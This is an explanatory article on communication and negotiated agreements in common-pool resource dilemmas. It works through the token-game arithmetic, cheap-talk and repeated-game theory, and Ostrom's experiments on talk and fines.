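# Communication and Negotiated Agreements in Shared-Resource Dilemmas

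## What is a shared-resource dilemma?

A shared-resource dilemma arises when several users draw on the same limited resource and each gains by taking more than is good for the group. The usual examples are fishing grounds, forests, pastures, irrigation canals and groundwater basins. When every user follows their own interest, the group earns less than it could, and sometimes the resource itself fails. Economists have analysed these dilemmas since the 1950s. Experimenters later recreated them in the laboratory with paid volunteers, and AI researchers now place learning programs and language models in similar situations. Many of these studies test whether users manage a resource better when they can talk, even if they cannot force one another to keep their promises.

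People in a shared-resource dilemma share a common-pool resource, which is a resource that is hard to fence off and from which one user's take leaves less for the others. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) adds that keeping people out need only be difficult, not impossible. Fish in open water are a common-pool resource because they are hard to guard and run out as people catch them. Fish in a private pond also run out, but they don't qualify because the owner can lock the gate. National defence is a public good instead, because it protects every resident whether or not they pay, and protecting one resident leaves no less protection for the others. The amount one user takes in one round is that user's harvest, which the experimental literature often calls "appropriation".

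Many common-pool resources pose no dilemma. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker (1990), in *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems*, list four conditions for one. What one user takes must reduce what remains, and there must be more than one user. The users' present behaviour must also leave them worse off than they could be, and there must be a coordinated alternative that they could adopt under their existing rules and whose benefits would exceed its costs, including the cost of running it. A large lake with a few anglers meets only the first two conditions, as does a fishery whose users long ago agreed on a rota that suits them. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker warn that officials who mistake such a resource for an unsolved dilemma and impose rules from outside may undo a solution that was working.

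### The token game

Experimenters study the dilemma under controlled conditions by reducing the resource to a payoff rule. Ostrom (2002) describes the standard version in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*. Eight people each receive 10 or 25 tokens in every round. They divide these between a private activity with a fixed return, which she likens to working for a wage, and a shared resource whose return depends on how much everyone puts in. A token in the shared resource stands for harvesting effort, such as an hour of fishing, and the number of tokens counts as the harvest. Players decide privately and learn the group's total but not who put in what. A session lasts 60 to 90 minutes and pays each person about $15 to $25.

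Ostrom gives the totals that theory predicts for this game, without the payoff coefficients behind them. Coefficients that fit appear in EconPort's *Investment Game*, an entry in an online handbook of experimental economics, which reports them for a closely similar experiment by Eva Ebenhöh. A token in the private activity earns 5 cents. If the group puts X tokens into the shared resource, the resource returns, in cents,

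F(X) = 23X − 0.25X²

and the players split this in proportion to the tokens each put in. Every token in the resource therefore earns 23 − 0.25X. The first tokens earn almost 23 cents apiece, and each further token lowers the return on all the tokens by a quarter of a cent.

The group's net yield is what it earns from the resource beyond what the same tokens would have earned in the private activity:

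F(X) − 5X = 18X − 0.25X²

This expression peaks at X = 36, where its slope, 18 − 0.5X, is zero. That is the group optimum, the total harvest that gives the group its highest payoff. The net yield there is 648 − 324 = 324 cents a round.

If the other seven players put in Y tokens between them, a player who puts in x earns x(18 − 0.25(x + Y)) cents beyond the private return, which is largest at x = 36 − Y/2. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice, so each player's x must be the best response to the other seven. If all eight choose the same number, then x = 36 − 7x/2, which gives x = 8 and a group total of 64. The net yield falls to 1,152 − 1,024 = 128 cents. When the other seven each choose 8, a player earns 16 cents beyond the private return by choosing 8, and 15.75 by choosing either 7 or 9.

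| Tokens per player | Group total | Return per token in the resource (cents) | Net yield (cents) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 36 | 14 | 324 | 100% |
| 5 | 40 | 13 | 320 | 98.8% |
| 6 | 48 | 11 | 288 | 88.9% |
| 7 | 56 | 9 | 224 | 69.1% |
| 8 | 64 | 7 | 128 | 39.5% |
| 9 | 72 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 80 | 3 | −160 | below zero |

The gap between 36 and 64 arises because each player bears only a small part of the damage that an extra token does. If everyone in the group has put in 5 tokens and one player adds a sixth, that player's income from the resource rises from 65 cents to 76.5. The token would have earned 5 cents privately, so the player gains 6.5 cents. The other seven players hold 35 tokens in the resource, each of which now earns a quarter of a cent less, so together they lose 8.75 cents. The group as a whole is 2.25 cents worse off.

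More players make this worse. For any resource with this quadratic return and n identical players, the equilibrium net yield is 4n/(n + 1)² of the maximum: 89% with two players, 64% with four, 39.5% with eight and about 4% with a hundred. As n grows, the total approaches 72 tokens, where a token in the resource earns the same 5 cents as a token outside it and the net yield falls to zero. H. Scott Gordon reached this result for open-access fisheries in 1954, and economists call it rent dissipation. Ostrom's equilibrium of 64 tokens and her figure of 39% of the optimum follow from eight players and an optimum of 36 tokens, whatever the exact payments, so only the 36 helps confirm the payment coefficients.

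Overuse reduces net yield by a larger percentage than it reduces players' total earnings, because net yield leaves out money the players would have made anyway. With 25 tokens each, a player takes home 165.5 cents a round at the group optimum and 141 at the equilibrium, a loss of about 15%, while the net yield drops by 60%. Larger endowments also make more overuse possible. Eight players with 10 tokens each can put at most 80 into the resource, but with 25 each they can put in 200, far more than the 92 at which the resource returns nothing. Ostrom compares the smaller endowment to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws and the larger one to farmers with chain saws.

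Textbooks often present the commons as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-person game in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. The token game is similar, but a player's best move depends on what the others do. If the other seven put in 40 tokens between them, the best response is to put in 16; if they put in 72, it is to put in none. Both games are social dilemmas, since each person does better by not cooperating when the rest cooperate, but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. Gardner and colleagues point out that some commons problems have a different structure. Two farmers may share a flood dike that either could maintain alone. Each would rather do all the work than lose the crops, but hopes the other will do it. Game theorists call this Chicken. If the dike needs both farmers' work, each is glad to work provided the other does, which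 makes it an Assurance game. Talking can more easily bring about cooperation in an Assurance game, because a farmer who believes the other's promise has no reason to break their own.

Gardner and colleagues also describe a Sri Lankan fishing village, studied by Alexander, where people faced the same incentives. In the early 1900s the villagers jointly owned about 20 large beach nets and used them in rotation. Each net had eight shares, so a man with one share received 1/160 of the annual catch. Two sons who inherited that share would each get 1/320, but if one of them helped build a twenty-first net instead, each would get 1/168. A new net cost about three times an average household's yearly income and caught few extra fish, since the nets had to go into the water one after another, but it gave its owners more of the village's catch. The population grew, a new law opened ownership to outsiders,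 officials did not enforce the law's limit on nets, and a road and an ice factory helped push up the price of fish. By 1971 there were 100 nets, although 20 to 30 would have been enough, and the average net went out seven times a year.

### When the resource regrows

In the token game, every round starts fresh. A group that puts in 64 tokens in one round earns 196 cents less than the optimum but can still earn the full 324 cents in the next. Fish and trees do not reset this way. Gardner and colleagues distinguish the stock, which is the resource itself, from the flow of units that people take from it, and use this distinction to divide commons problems into two types. In appropriation problems, the yield is given, and users must decide how much effort to spend on it and who gets what. In provision problems, today's use changes what the resource can produce later. The token game is purely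 an appropriation problem, while most natural resources pose both.

Suppose a lake is full at 120 tonnes of fish, and whatever the fishers leave at the end of a round grows by half before the next. If eight fishers together take 40 tonnes, the remaining 80 regrow to 120. Forty tonnes is the sustainability threshold, the largest total harvest after which the stock regrows to its present level. If each fisher instead takes 8 tonnes, 64 in all, the remaining 56 regrow only to 84. If they take 64 again, 20 remain and regrow to 30. In the third round they take all 30, leaving nothing to regrow, and their total catch is 158 tonnes. A group that kept to 40 tonnes a round would have caught 160 by the end of the fourth round and would still have a full lake.

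The threshold changes with the stock. It is 28 tonnes when the stock is 84 tonnes and 10 when the stock is 30, so a quota that was safe in the first round can be ruinous in the second. A plan for 36 tokens in the token game never needs revising, but users of the lake must track the stock and revise their plan, which gives them more to discuss and more chances to make mistakes. They can still restore the stock for a time (after the first bad round, one round without fishing would refill the lake), but not once it reaches zero. The simulated fishery in which researchers test language-model agents regrows in this way.

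Concern for the future makes each fisher only a little more careful. A tonne left in the water becomes 1.5 tonnes next round, but if the eight fishers share the next catch equally, the one who left it gets back less than 0.2 tonnes.

*Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources* (Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports a laboratory game in which the shared resource had a chance of being permanently destroyed. In one version, the equilibrium carried a significant risk of destruction, and every group destroyed the resource, most of them quickly. Another version had a safe equilibrium with close to the best possible earnings, but players still did not settle on it. The risk of losing the resource was not enough to make players restrain themselves, even when restraint was consistent with self-interest.

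Outside the laboratory, shared resources collapse in several ways. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, mention fish populations that crash and forests that no longer regrow as fast as people cut them. Gardner and colleagues describe coastal groundwater basins in Southern California, where pumping above the average safe yield lets seawater in. The salt makes the basin unusable for storing drinking water, so the pumpers lose both their water and their storage, which is extremely expensive to replace. A resource that nature doesn't replenish, such as an oil field, has no safe rate of use, so users can only choose how fast to exhaust it.

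### Three things called communication

Players cannot talk in the baseline token game. When experimenters let them talk, "communication" can mean exchanging information, stating intentions or negotiating an agreement. These differ in what would count as a speaker going back on their word.

Information is a statement about the game or the state of the resource, such as "the group earns most at 36 tokens" or "the lake held 84 tonnes this morning". It can be false, and a player may lie to gain an advantage, but the speaker cannot break it because it contains no promise. A stated intention is a claim about the speaker's own next move, such as "I will put in five". Nobody else has to answer it or do anything in return. The speaker can break it by putting in eight. The difference between the announced harvest and the actual harvest is the say-do gap.

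An agreement is a harvest plan that the group settles by talking. It needs a proposal and other people's consent, and it has to fix each person's share as well as the total. Dividing the total is hard even in this simple game, because the optimal 36 tokens do not divide evenly among eight players. Four people could put in 4 and four could put in 5, but those with 5 would earn 45 cents beyond the private return and those with 4 would earn 36. The group could take turns. It could also have everyone put in 5, or everyone 4, and either plan yields 320 cents, only 4 short of the maximum. Ostrom reports that players in these experiments discuss which total earns the group most and then a formula for dividing it.

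The medium of communication is separate from the kind of message. People can negotiate face to face or through a computer. In *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002) compared three forms of communication to find out which elements of talk are essential. They used a public-goods game, in which players contribute to a common fund instead of drawing from a common pool.

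Under the standard rules, the experimenters do not penalize players for breaking stated intentions or agreements, and each player decides anonymously after the discussion ends. Players' messages are therefore cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send, bind nobody and leave the payoffs unchanged. A player who exceeds an agreed share while the others keep to theirs earns more that round. The others can see from the total that somebody cheated, but not who. If the group meets again before the next round, they can complain. Ostrom counts such scolding as a mild sanction, though it takes no money from anyone.

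An agreement becomes enforceable only when someone adds a penalty for breaking it. In some versions of the token game, players can pay a fee to fine another player, so taking too much may cost more than it earns. Ostrom and colleagues tested communication alone, fines alone, and the two together. Their paper's title echoes Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words.

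## Why does game theory predict that talk will not help?

A promise that nobody enforces does not change anyone's payoffs, so players who care only about their own money should act the same with or without a discussion. Ostrom and colleagues note that political theorists often assume the same about any commitment that people are strongly tempted to break. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002) apply the argument to the token game in *Appropriating the Commons*. Selfish players will break a promise when keeping it would cost them money, so talking does not change how much they harvest.

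The prediction that talk will not help is right for a single round of the token game if players are selfish. It is wrong about cheap talk (messages that do not directly affect payoffs) in general. Selfish people sometimes have good reason to believe such messages, and since the early 1980s game theorists have worked out when they do.

### When costless messages carry information

The theory began with private information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who does not, but whose action affects how well both of them do. The survey *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, and an employer who must assign her a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would enjoy only the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer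 can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

Many situations fall between these two. Suppose that ability runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that Sally wants the employer to think her 10 points better than she is, but no more, because she could not cope with a job that was far too hard. She can't credibly report an exact figure, because if she added 10 points, the employer would subtract 10, and she would then add 20. But she can credibly say whether her ability is above or below 30. An employer who hears "below 30" estimates 15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above 30" estimates 65. If Sally's ability is exactly 30, she would like the estimate to be 40, which is midway between the two. If her ability is lower,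 she prefers an estimate of 15, and if it is higher, she prefers 65, so she tells the truth. Sobel and Crawford showed that talk in their model always takes this form: the sender divides the range into intervals and reports only which one the truth lies in. The further apart the two people's interests are, the vaguer the talk becomes. If Sally wanted the employer to overrate her by 25 points or more, no message would carry any information.

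Every game of this kind also has an equilibrium in which talk means nothing. If the employer ignores whatever Sally says, she loses nothing by saying things unrelated to her ability, and if she does, the employer is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Because it always exists, the theory can show that talk might matter but not that it must. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd when people share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. In their view, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

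This sort of talk can do little in the token game, because everyone knows the payoff rule. A player who points out that the group earns most at 36 tokens tells fully rational players nothing new. On a lake, one fisher may know more than the rest about the fish stock. But if a low estimate makes the others fish less, that fisher wants them to believe the stock is low whether or not it is, just as Sally may want the demanding job whether or not she can do it. Selfish listeners should therefore ignore the estimate.

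### When a promise is credible

A promise is about what the speaker will do, so the listener has more to check. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants to send it when, and only when, it is true. They call it self-committing if the speaker's best move, once the listener believes the message, is to do as they said. The announced action and the listener's best response to it then form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together and the town has three equally good restaurants. If Susan says "I'm going to the second one", her message is self-committing, because if Roberto believes it he will go there and she will want to join him. It is also self-signalling, because she would gain nothing by sending him to the wrong place.

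Farrell and Rabin then put the same pair in a prisoner's dilemma, a joint project where each can put in high or low effort. Both earn 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that person earns 5 and the other earns 8. Susan's promise to work hard is not self-committing, because she earns more by slacking even if Roberto believes her. It is not self-signalling either, because she wants him to work hard whatever she plans to do. Even if he believed her, he would earn more by slacking.

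Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, argued that even a self-committing promise may not be safe to believe. Farrell and Rabin retell his example as a hunt. Artemis and Calliope each choose between stag and rabbits. They earn 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. Artemis's promise to hunt stag is self-committing, since she does best to hunt stag if Calliope does. But Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag even if she hunts rabbits herself, because she then earns 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise whatever she meant to do, so Calliope learns nothing from it. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann as saying that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". The doubt matters because hunting stag is risky.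 It is the better choice only for a hunter who is at least 87.5% sure that the other will do the same.

Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still help the two hunters a lot in coordinating on the stag. The experiments in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 2001) tend to support Aumann. Agreements to play an equilibrium were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice. That condition holds in every commons, because each user is better off when the others take less.

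### The promise to put in 4.5 tokens

Suppose eight players with 25 tokens each agree, before a single round of the token game, to put 4.5 tokens each into the shared resource. The table gives one player's earnings in cents if the other seven keep the agreement and if they play the equilibrium of 8 tokens each.

| The player puts in | Others put in 4.5 each | Others put in 8 each |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 tokens | 165.5 | 137.9 |
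| 8 tokens | 190 | 141 |
| 20 tokens | 227.5 | 105 |

The promise to put in 4.5 tokens each is not self-committing, because a player who expects the others to keep it earns more by breaking it. If the other seven keep it, they put in 31.5 tokens between them, and the player's best reply is 36 − 31.5/2, or about 20 tokens. That earns the player 62 cents more than keeping the promise. The other seven then earn 148 cents each, about 17 less than they expected, and the group as a whole is 60 cents worse off. All eight players can work this out, so none of them should expect the rest to stop at 4.5. If they are selfish, they end up putting in 8 tokens each and earning 141 cents.

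The promise is also not self-signalling, because every player wants the others to honour the agreement, including a player who intends to break it. In every row, the player earns more when the others hold back. Their restraint is worth 28 cents to someone who puts in 4.5 tokens and 122.5 cents to someone who puts in 20, so players who mean to cheat gain the most from persuading the others to hold back. Laboratory volunteers keep such promises far more often than this reasoning predicts, but their monetary incentives do not explain why.

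A player who promises restraint without asking for anything in return does worse than one who says nothing. If one player announced 4.5 tokens and the other seven believed it, each of them would do best to raise their own harvest from 8 tokens to about 8.4. The speaker would then earn less than the 141 cents they would have earned by saying nothing, whether or not they kept the promise. A selfish speaker would rather announce a huge harvest to frighten the others into cutting theirs, but that announcement is not self-committing. If the others believed a threat of 20 tokens and cut back to 6.5 each, the speaker would earn the most by harvesting only about 13.

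### When the group will meet again

People share most commons over many rounds, so someone who breaks an agreement today may suffer for it later. Whether this leads the players to keep the agreement depends on what they know about when the game will end.

Suppose everyone knows that there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, players have no later rounds to consider, so each puts in 8 tokens whatever happened before. In the ninth, players can foresee that nothing they do will change the tenth, so they have no reason to hold back, and each puts in 8 again. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It works here because, as Falk and colleagues show, a single round has only one equilibrium for selfish players, so the group cannot promise a better final round or threaten a worse one to influence earlier choices.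 Even if the group talks before every round, the predicted group total is still 64 tokens each time. Over the ten rounds, each player earns 245 cents less than the agreement would have paid.

Backward induction requires a known last round, so it does not apply if the game continues after each round with probability p. The players can then agree to put in 4.5 tokens each for as long as the total stays at 36, and to put in 8 each forever once it goes higher. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. The players need not know who cheated, since the total alone triggers the punishment. No player gains by abandoning the punishment alone, because 8 tokens is the best reply when the other seven put in 8 each.

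A player who always keeps the agreement expects 165.5/(1 − p) cents in all. One who breaks it expects 227.5 now and 141 in each later round, which comes to 227.5 + 141p/(1 − p). Keeping it pays at least as well when

p ≥ (227.5 − 165.5) / (227.5 − 141) = 62/86.5 ≈ 0.72

A player who cheats gains 62 cents once and loses 24.5 cents in every later round, so players keep the agreement if they expect at least two and a half more rounds on average, which requires a probability of about 0.72 that each round is followed by another. With 10 tokens each instead of 25, a player who cheats can take less, and the required probability falls to about 0.59. It rises with group size. For n players with enough tokens to cheat as much as they like, it is (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1), or 0.61 for four players and 0.96 for a hundred.

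A group that expects to interact for less time can settle for a looser agreement. The gain from cheating is proportional to the square of the distance between the agreed harvest and 8 tokens, so moving the agreed harvest slightly closer to 8 removes much of the temptation.

| Agreed tokens each | Earnings if all keep it (cents) | Earnings from the best breach (cents) | Lowest probability of another round |
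|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 165.5 | 227.5 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 165 | 210.6 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 161 | 181.3 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 153 | 158.1 | 0.30 |

If the probability of another round is 0.8, all four agreements in the table are equilibria, and so is having no agreement and putting in 8 tokens every round. Talk doesn't change the payoffs, but it can help even selfish players choose among these equilibria, because somebody has to propose a harvest and the others have to know that everyone has accepted it.

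Farrell and Rabin doubt that talk will always lead players to a good equilibrium. In their example, one of two competing firms says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If both mean to follow a trigger strategy, the proposal is self-committing, but it is not self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cut output, if only for one period. Likewise, a cheat in the token game who talks the others into an agreement earns 227.5 cents once and 141 thereafter, rather than 141 from the start. Farrell and Rabin note that the proposal would become self-signalling if the punishment left a cheat worse off than if the firms had never agreed. In the token game, the punishment of putting in 8 tokens each is too mild for that.

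Disagreement over shares adds another difficulty. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) showed that talk helps firms coordinate on which of them should enter a market with room for only one, but cannot coordinate them completely if their interests conflict even slightly. Eight identical players can split the tokens equally, but fishers with different boats may each argue for the division that suits them and lose much of the gain by quarreling.

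Further talk undermines the trigger strategy. Suppose someone cheats and the group switches to 8 tokens each. Everybody now earns 141 cents a round, including the seven who did nothing wrong, when they could all be earning 165.5. If they can talk again, somebody will suggest letting the matter drop, and all eight gain by agreeing. But a player who foresees this forgiveness expects 227.5 cents for cheating and 165.5 in every round afterwards, so the threat deters nobody. Economists call this problem renegotiation. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studied it in a shared fishery and defined a "renegotiation proof" equilibrium.

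A group can meet the objection by punishing only the cheat. Suppose the cheat must put in nothing for two rounds while the other seven raise their combined harvest to 48 tokens. Each of the seven then earns about 41 cents beyond the private return, slightly more than the 40.5 they earned under the original agreement, so they have no reason to return to it early. The cheat could refuse and earn 36 cents at once by putting in 12 tokens, but would then have to start the two rounds over. The cheat does better to accept the punishment if the probability of another round is at least about 0.94. This plan requires much more patience than the simple trigger, and it works only if the players know who cheated, which they cannot see in the standard token game.

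### When the resource regrows

A resource that regrows gives its users a further reason to limit their harvest. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) analyses two fishing fleets that share one stock. Each fleet anticipates what the other will do but reacts only to the present stock, not to the other's past behaviour, so neither can punish a broken promise as such.

In their model, a stock s left in the water grows to s^α by the next season, where α is a number between 0 and 1 and an unfished stock settles at 1. Each fleet values a catch by its logarithm and gives next season a weight β relative to this one. Cooperating fleets leave a fraction αβ of the stock in the water, while two rival fleets leave αβ/(2 − αβ). If α is 0.5 and β is 0.9, cooperating fleets leave 45% and rival fleets 29%. The stock then settles at 45% or 29% of its unfished level, and the rivals catch about 17%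 less fish a season. With eight rival fleets, the stock settles at 9% of its unfished level and the catch is about a third of the cooperative catch. Akao and Sorger (2012) stress that this outcome is sustainable, since the stock is smaller than it should be but does not disappear. The logarithm guarantees this, however, because it makes a season without any fish infinitely bad for every fleet.

Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, studied the same kind of game and found that overuse is not inevitable, even among users who react only to the stock. In one of their examples, the users take too little. Such users' payoffs still always fall short of the best possible. A plan based only on the stock can restrain people because the stock reflects their past use. Suppose each of two fleets plans to fish lightly while the stock is above some level and heavily once it drops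 below. If one fleet overfishes today and pushes the stock below that level, both will fish heavily tomorrow, so it may do better to hold back.

Tragedy is therefore only one of several possible outcomes. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that such a game has infinitely many equilibria if the resource is productive enough. All of them eventually lead to overuse, but some keep the stock close to its best level for an arbitrarily long time. With enough users, fishing as hard as possible can also be an equilibrium. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* recounts Dutta's 1995 proof that sufficiently patient users can sustain cooperation if they can also react to one another's past behaviour.

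A shared fishery can thus be closer to the stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. It then has good and bad equilibria, and a promise of restraint is self-committing, meaning that a fisher does best to keep it if the others believe it. Aumann's objection still applies, because every fisher wants the others to hold back whatever he plans to do himself.

Regrowth can also create a threat that later talk cannot withdraw. In the lake described earlier, eight fishers can each catch 5 tonnes every round from a full stock of 120. If seven do so and the eighth has a boat big enough to take the other 85 tonnes, the eighth gains an extra 80 tonnes at once, but the lake is then empty and no agreement can refill it. Restraint is worthwhile only if that fisher expects at least 17 rounds in all, which means a probability of another round of about 0.94. Smaller boats reduce the temptation, and Dasgupta,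 Mitra and Sorger find a related effect in their own model of a regrowing commons, where a sudden fall in the cost of harvesting can tip an unmanaged commons into ruin.

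## What did talk do in laboratory commons experiments?

In theory, selfish players in the token game put 64 tokens into the shared resource whether or not they can talk first. Ostrom and colleagues tested that prediction on groups of eight volunteers. Some groups made their choices without talking or fining. Others could talk (once or before every round), pay to fine one another, or do both. The team published results in articles from 1990 onwards. *Rules, games, and common-pool resources* (Ostrom, Gardner and Walker, 1994) reported a fuller set, and *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) summarised the findings.

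*Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource* (Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues, 2014), which later reworked the book's data, gives the payment rule used in the worked examples above. Players with 10 tokens received one real US cent for each cent in the game, and players with 25 tokens received half a cent.

### Groups that could not talk

Groups whose members had 10 tokens each earned 37% of the maximum net yield on average, close to the 39% that theory predicts. Groups whose members had 25 tokens each averaged −3%, so they would have done slightly better by not using the resource.

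The averages don't show how much play varied. Hardly anyone put in 8 tokens, the equilibrium choice. Totals climbed until the return collapsed, players cut back, the return recovered, and totals climbed again. Afterwards, players told the experimenters that they had used rules of thumb, such as putting in more whenever a token in the resource had earned over 5 cents in the previous round and less whenever it had earned under 5. At the equilibrium total of 64 tokens, the return is 7 cents, so a player following this rule adds more. If everyone follows it, the total moves towards 72 tokens, where the return is 5 cents and the net yield is zero. Groups with 10 tokens per player had too few to go far past 72, but groups with 25 per player did go well past it.

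Ostrom reports that Peter Deadman later programmed artificial agents with rules like these. His agents produced the same swings, averaging near the equilibrium with 10 tokens and near zero with 25. Groups that cannot talk thus perform roughly as theory predicts, at least with small endowments, without reasoning the way the theory assumes.

Players with 25 tokens also improved with practice, from −21.5% in the first five rounds to 33.8% in rounds 16 to 20. Testing the effect of talk or fines therefore requires comparing groups at the same stage of the session.

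### Discussion before every round

In the sessions with repeated talk, groups first played ten rounds in silence. The experimenters then announced that an open discussion would come before each remaining round. Players left their terminals, sat facing one another, talked, and went back to enter their choices privately. Buckley and colleagues give the net yield, as a share of the maximum, in blocks of five rounds:

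| Groups | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 | Rounds 11–15 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, no talk (3 groups) | 52.3% | 35.8% | 35.8% | 36.4% | – |
| 10 tokens, talk from round 11 (4 groups) | 32.8% | 27.5% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 25 tokens, no talk (3 groups) | −21.5% | −3.0% | 16.8% | 33.8% | – |
| 25 tokens, talk from round 11 (6 groups) | 10.3% | −12.3% | 71.0% | 78.5% | 61.8% |

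The change came at once and was very large. With 10 tokens each, groups went from about a quarter of the maximum to nearly all of it as soon as they could talk. With 25 tokens each, they went from losing money on the resource to earning most of what it could give, although the silent groups were slowly improving too. (Ostrom puts the 25-token groups at 62% with talk. That matches their last five rounds; the three blocks average about 70%.)

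Players used the discussions to work out how their choices affected the total, find the plan that would earn the group most, and promise one another to follow it. The 10-token results suggest that these plans became quite exact. Equal shares of 4 or 5 tokens earn only 98.8% of the maximum, so groups at 100% must have split the optimal total of 36 tokens unevenly. Working back from the yields, Buckley and colleagues estimate totals of about 41 tokens in the first block with talk, 40 in the second and 36 in the third. Groups seem to have started with the obvious equal share of 5 and then refined it. But a total below 36 earns the same as one equally far above it, so groups in the first two blocks may have been under 36 rather than over.

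Players mostly kept their agreements. In the 10-token groups, they exceeded the agreed harvest on 19 of 368 occasions (5%). In the 25-token groups, the rate was 13%. Groups still had to deal with cheating fairly often, because any one of their eight members could break the agreement. If breaches fell at random, a rate of 13% per person would produce at least one breach in two rounds out of every three, and a rate of 5% would produce one in one round out of three.

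A group that had agreed on 36 tokens and saw 44 on the screen knew that somebody had cheated but could not find out who. Players scolded the unknown offender in front of everybody, even though they had met only an hour earlier and the broken promise was worth a few cents. The 1994 book quotes one complaint, that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and reports that such remarks often brought the offender back to the agreed level.

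Players did not abandon the agreement after one breach, even though the trigger strategy called for it. Few took advantage of this forgiveness, although in theory it encourages cheating.

### Why the larger endowment was harder

Ostrom attributes the weaker result with 25 tokens to a greater temptation to break the agreement. The temptation was greater in game earnings but about the same in cash. If the others keep to 4.5 tokens each, a player's best breach gains 62 cents in the game with 25 tokens and about 36 with 10. But players with 25 tokens took home only half their game earnings, so they stood to gain 31 cents in cash, slightly less than players with 10.

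Cheating did more damage when players had more tokens. One player who cheats with all 10 tokens leaves the group with 98% of the maximum net yield. One who cheats with 20 tokens, the most profitable breach for someone with 25, leaves it with 81%. Buckley and colleagues find a similar pattern when they calculate what happens if part of the group holds back and the rest take whatever suits them. With 10 tokens each, six players can limit themselves to 4 tokens while two put in everything, and the group still earns 95% of the maximum. The six earn 28 cents each beyond the private return, compared with 16 if nobody had held back, so they gain by keeping the agreement going. In the corresponding arrangement with 25 tokens each, five players put in 7 tokens and three put in 9, and the group earns only 48%. The 1994 book calls the high-endowment game more fragile and compares it to a fishery with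 trawlers in place of small boats.

### Fines with and without an agreement

All the sessions with fines used 25 tokens, because participants broke agreements most often at that level. The figures below come from Ostrom and include the no-talk and repeated-talk results for comparison.

| Groups of eight with 25 tokens each | Net yield before the cost of fines | Net yield after it | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
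| No talk, no fines | −3% | – | – |
| Talk before every round, no fines | 62% | – | 13% |
| Fines, no talk | 39% | gain wiped out | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% | not given |
| Groups that wrote their own agreement and fines | 93% | not given | 4% |
| Groups that could have done so but did not | 56% | not given | 42% |

In the fines-only sessions, players first played ten rounds in which they could see what each person had put in. They were then told they could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents, depending on the session, to take 10 to 80 cents from another player. Players fined each other often, though a selfish player never would, since the person who fines pays the whole fee and everybody shares the benefit. They fined more when the fee was low and when each cent of it took more from the target, and they mostly fined whoever had taken the most from the shared resource. Some of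 those fined then retaliated against players with unusually low harvests, suspecting that these players had fined them. Ostrom calls this "blind revenge", and it meant that some fines fell on the people whose restraint the group needed.

Fines are also expensive. If one player pays 10 cents to fine another 40, the group loses 50 cents, because neither sum goes to anyone else. The resource can add at most 324 cents a round to what the group would earn without it, and three such fines cancel nearly half of that. Even before their cost, the fines probably didn't raise the yield much. The silent groups in the previous table had reached 34% by rounds 16 to 20 through practice alone, not far below the 39% with fines.

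Unlike the talking groups, the fines-only groups could see who had overharvested, but this helped them little. In later laboratory experiments, Janssen, Lee and Tyson found that restricting communication hurt groups more than restricting information did.

When players held one discussion before the fines began, yields rose to 85% of the maximum, or 69% after subtracting fees and fines. A likely reason is that with an agreed quota, everyone knows what counts as taking too much. Without one, a player who puts in 7 tokens may think that moderate and be baffled or angry when fined. It is hard to tell how much of the 85% came from the fines, because Ostrom's summary gives no yield for the sessions she and her colleagues ran with a single discussion and no fines or further discussion. After costs, one discussion with fines did about as well as discussion before every round without fines.

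The best results came from players who set their own penalties. The experimenters brought back people who had already played both the silent game and the game with fines, and held what Ostrom calls a "constitutional convention". Each group could decide whether to have fines, how large the fines and fees should be, and how many tokens each person should put in. Theory predicts that nobody will design rules, since doing so takes effort and benefits everyone equally, but four of the six groups did. They chose fines of between 10 cents and a dollar, earned 93% of the maximum, and had a breach rate of 4%. With so few breaches, the fines cannot have cost much.

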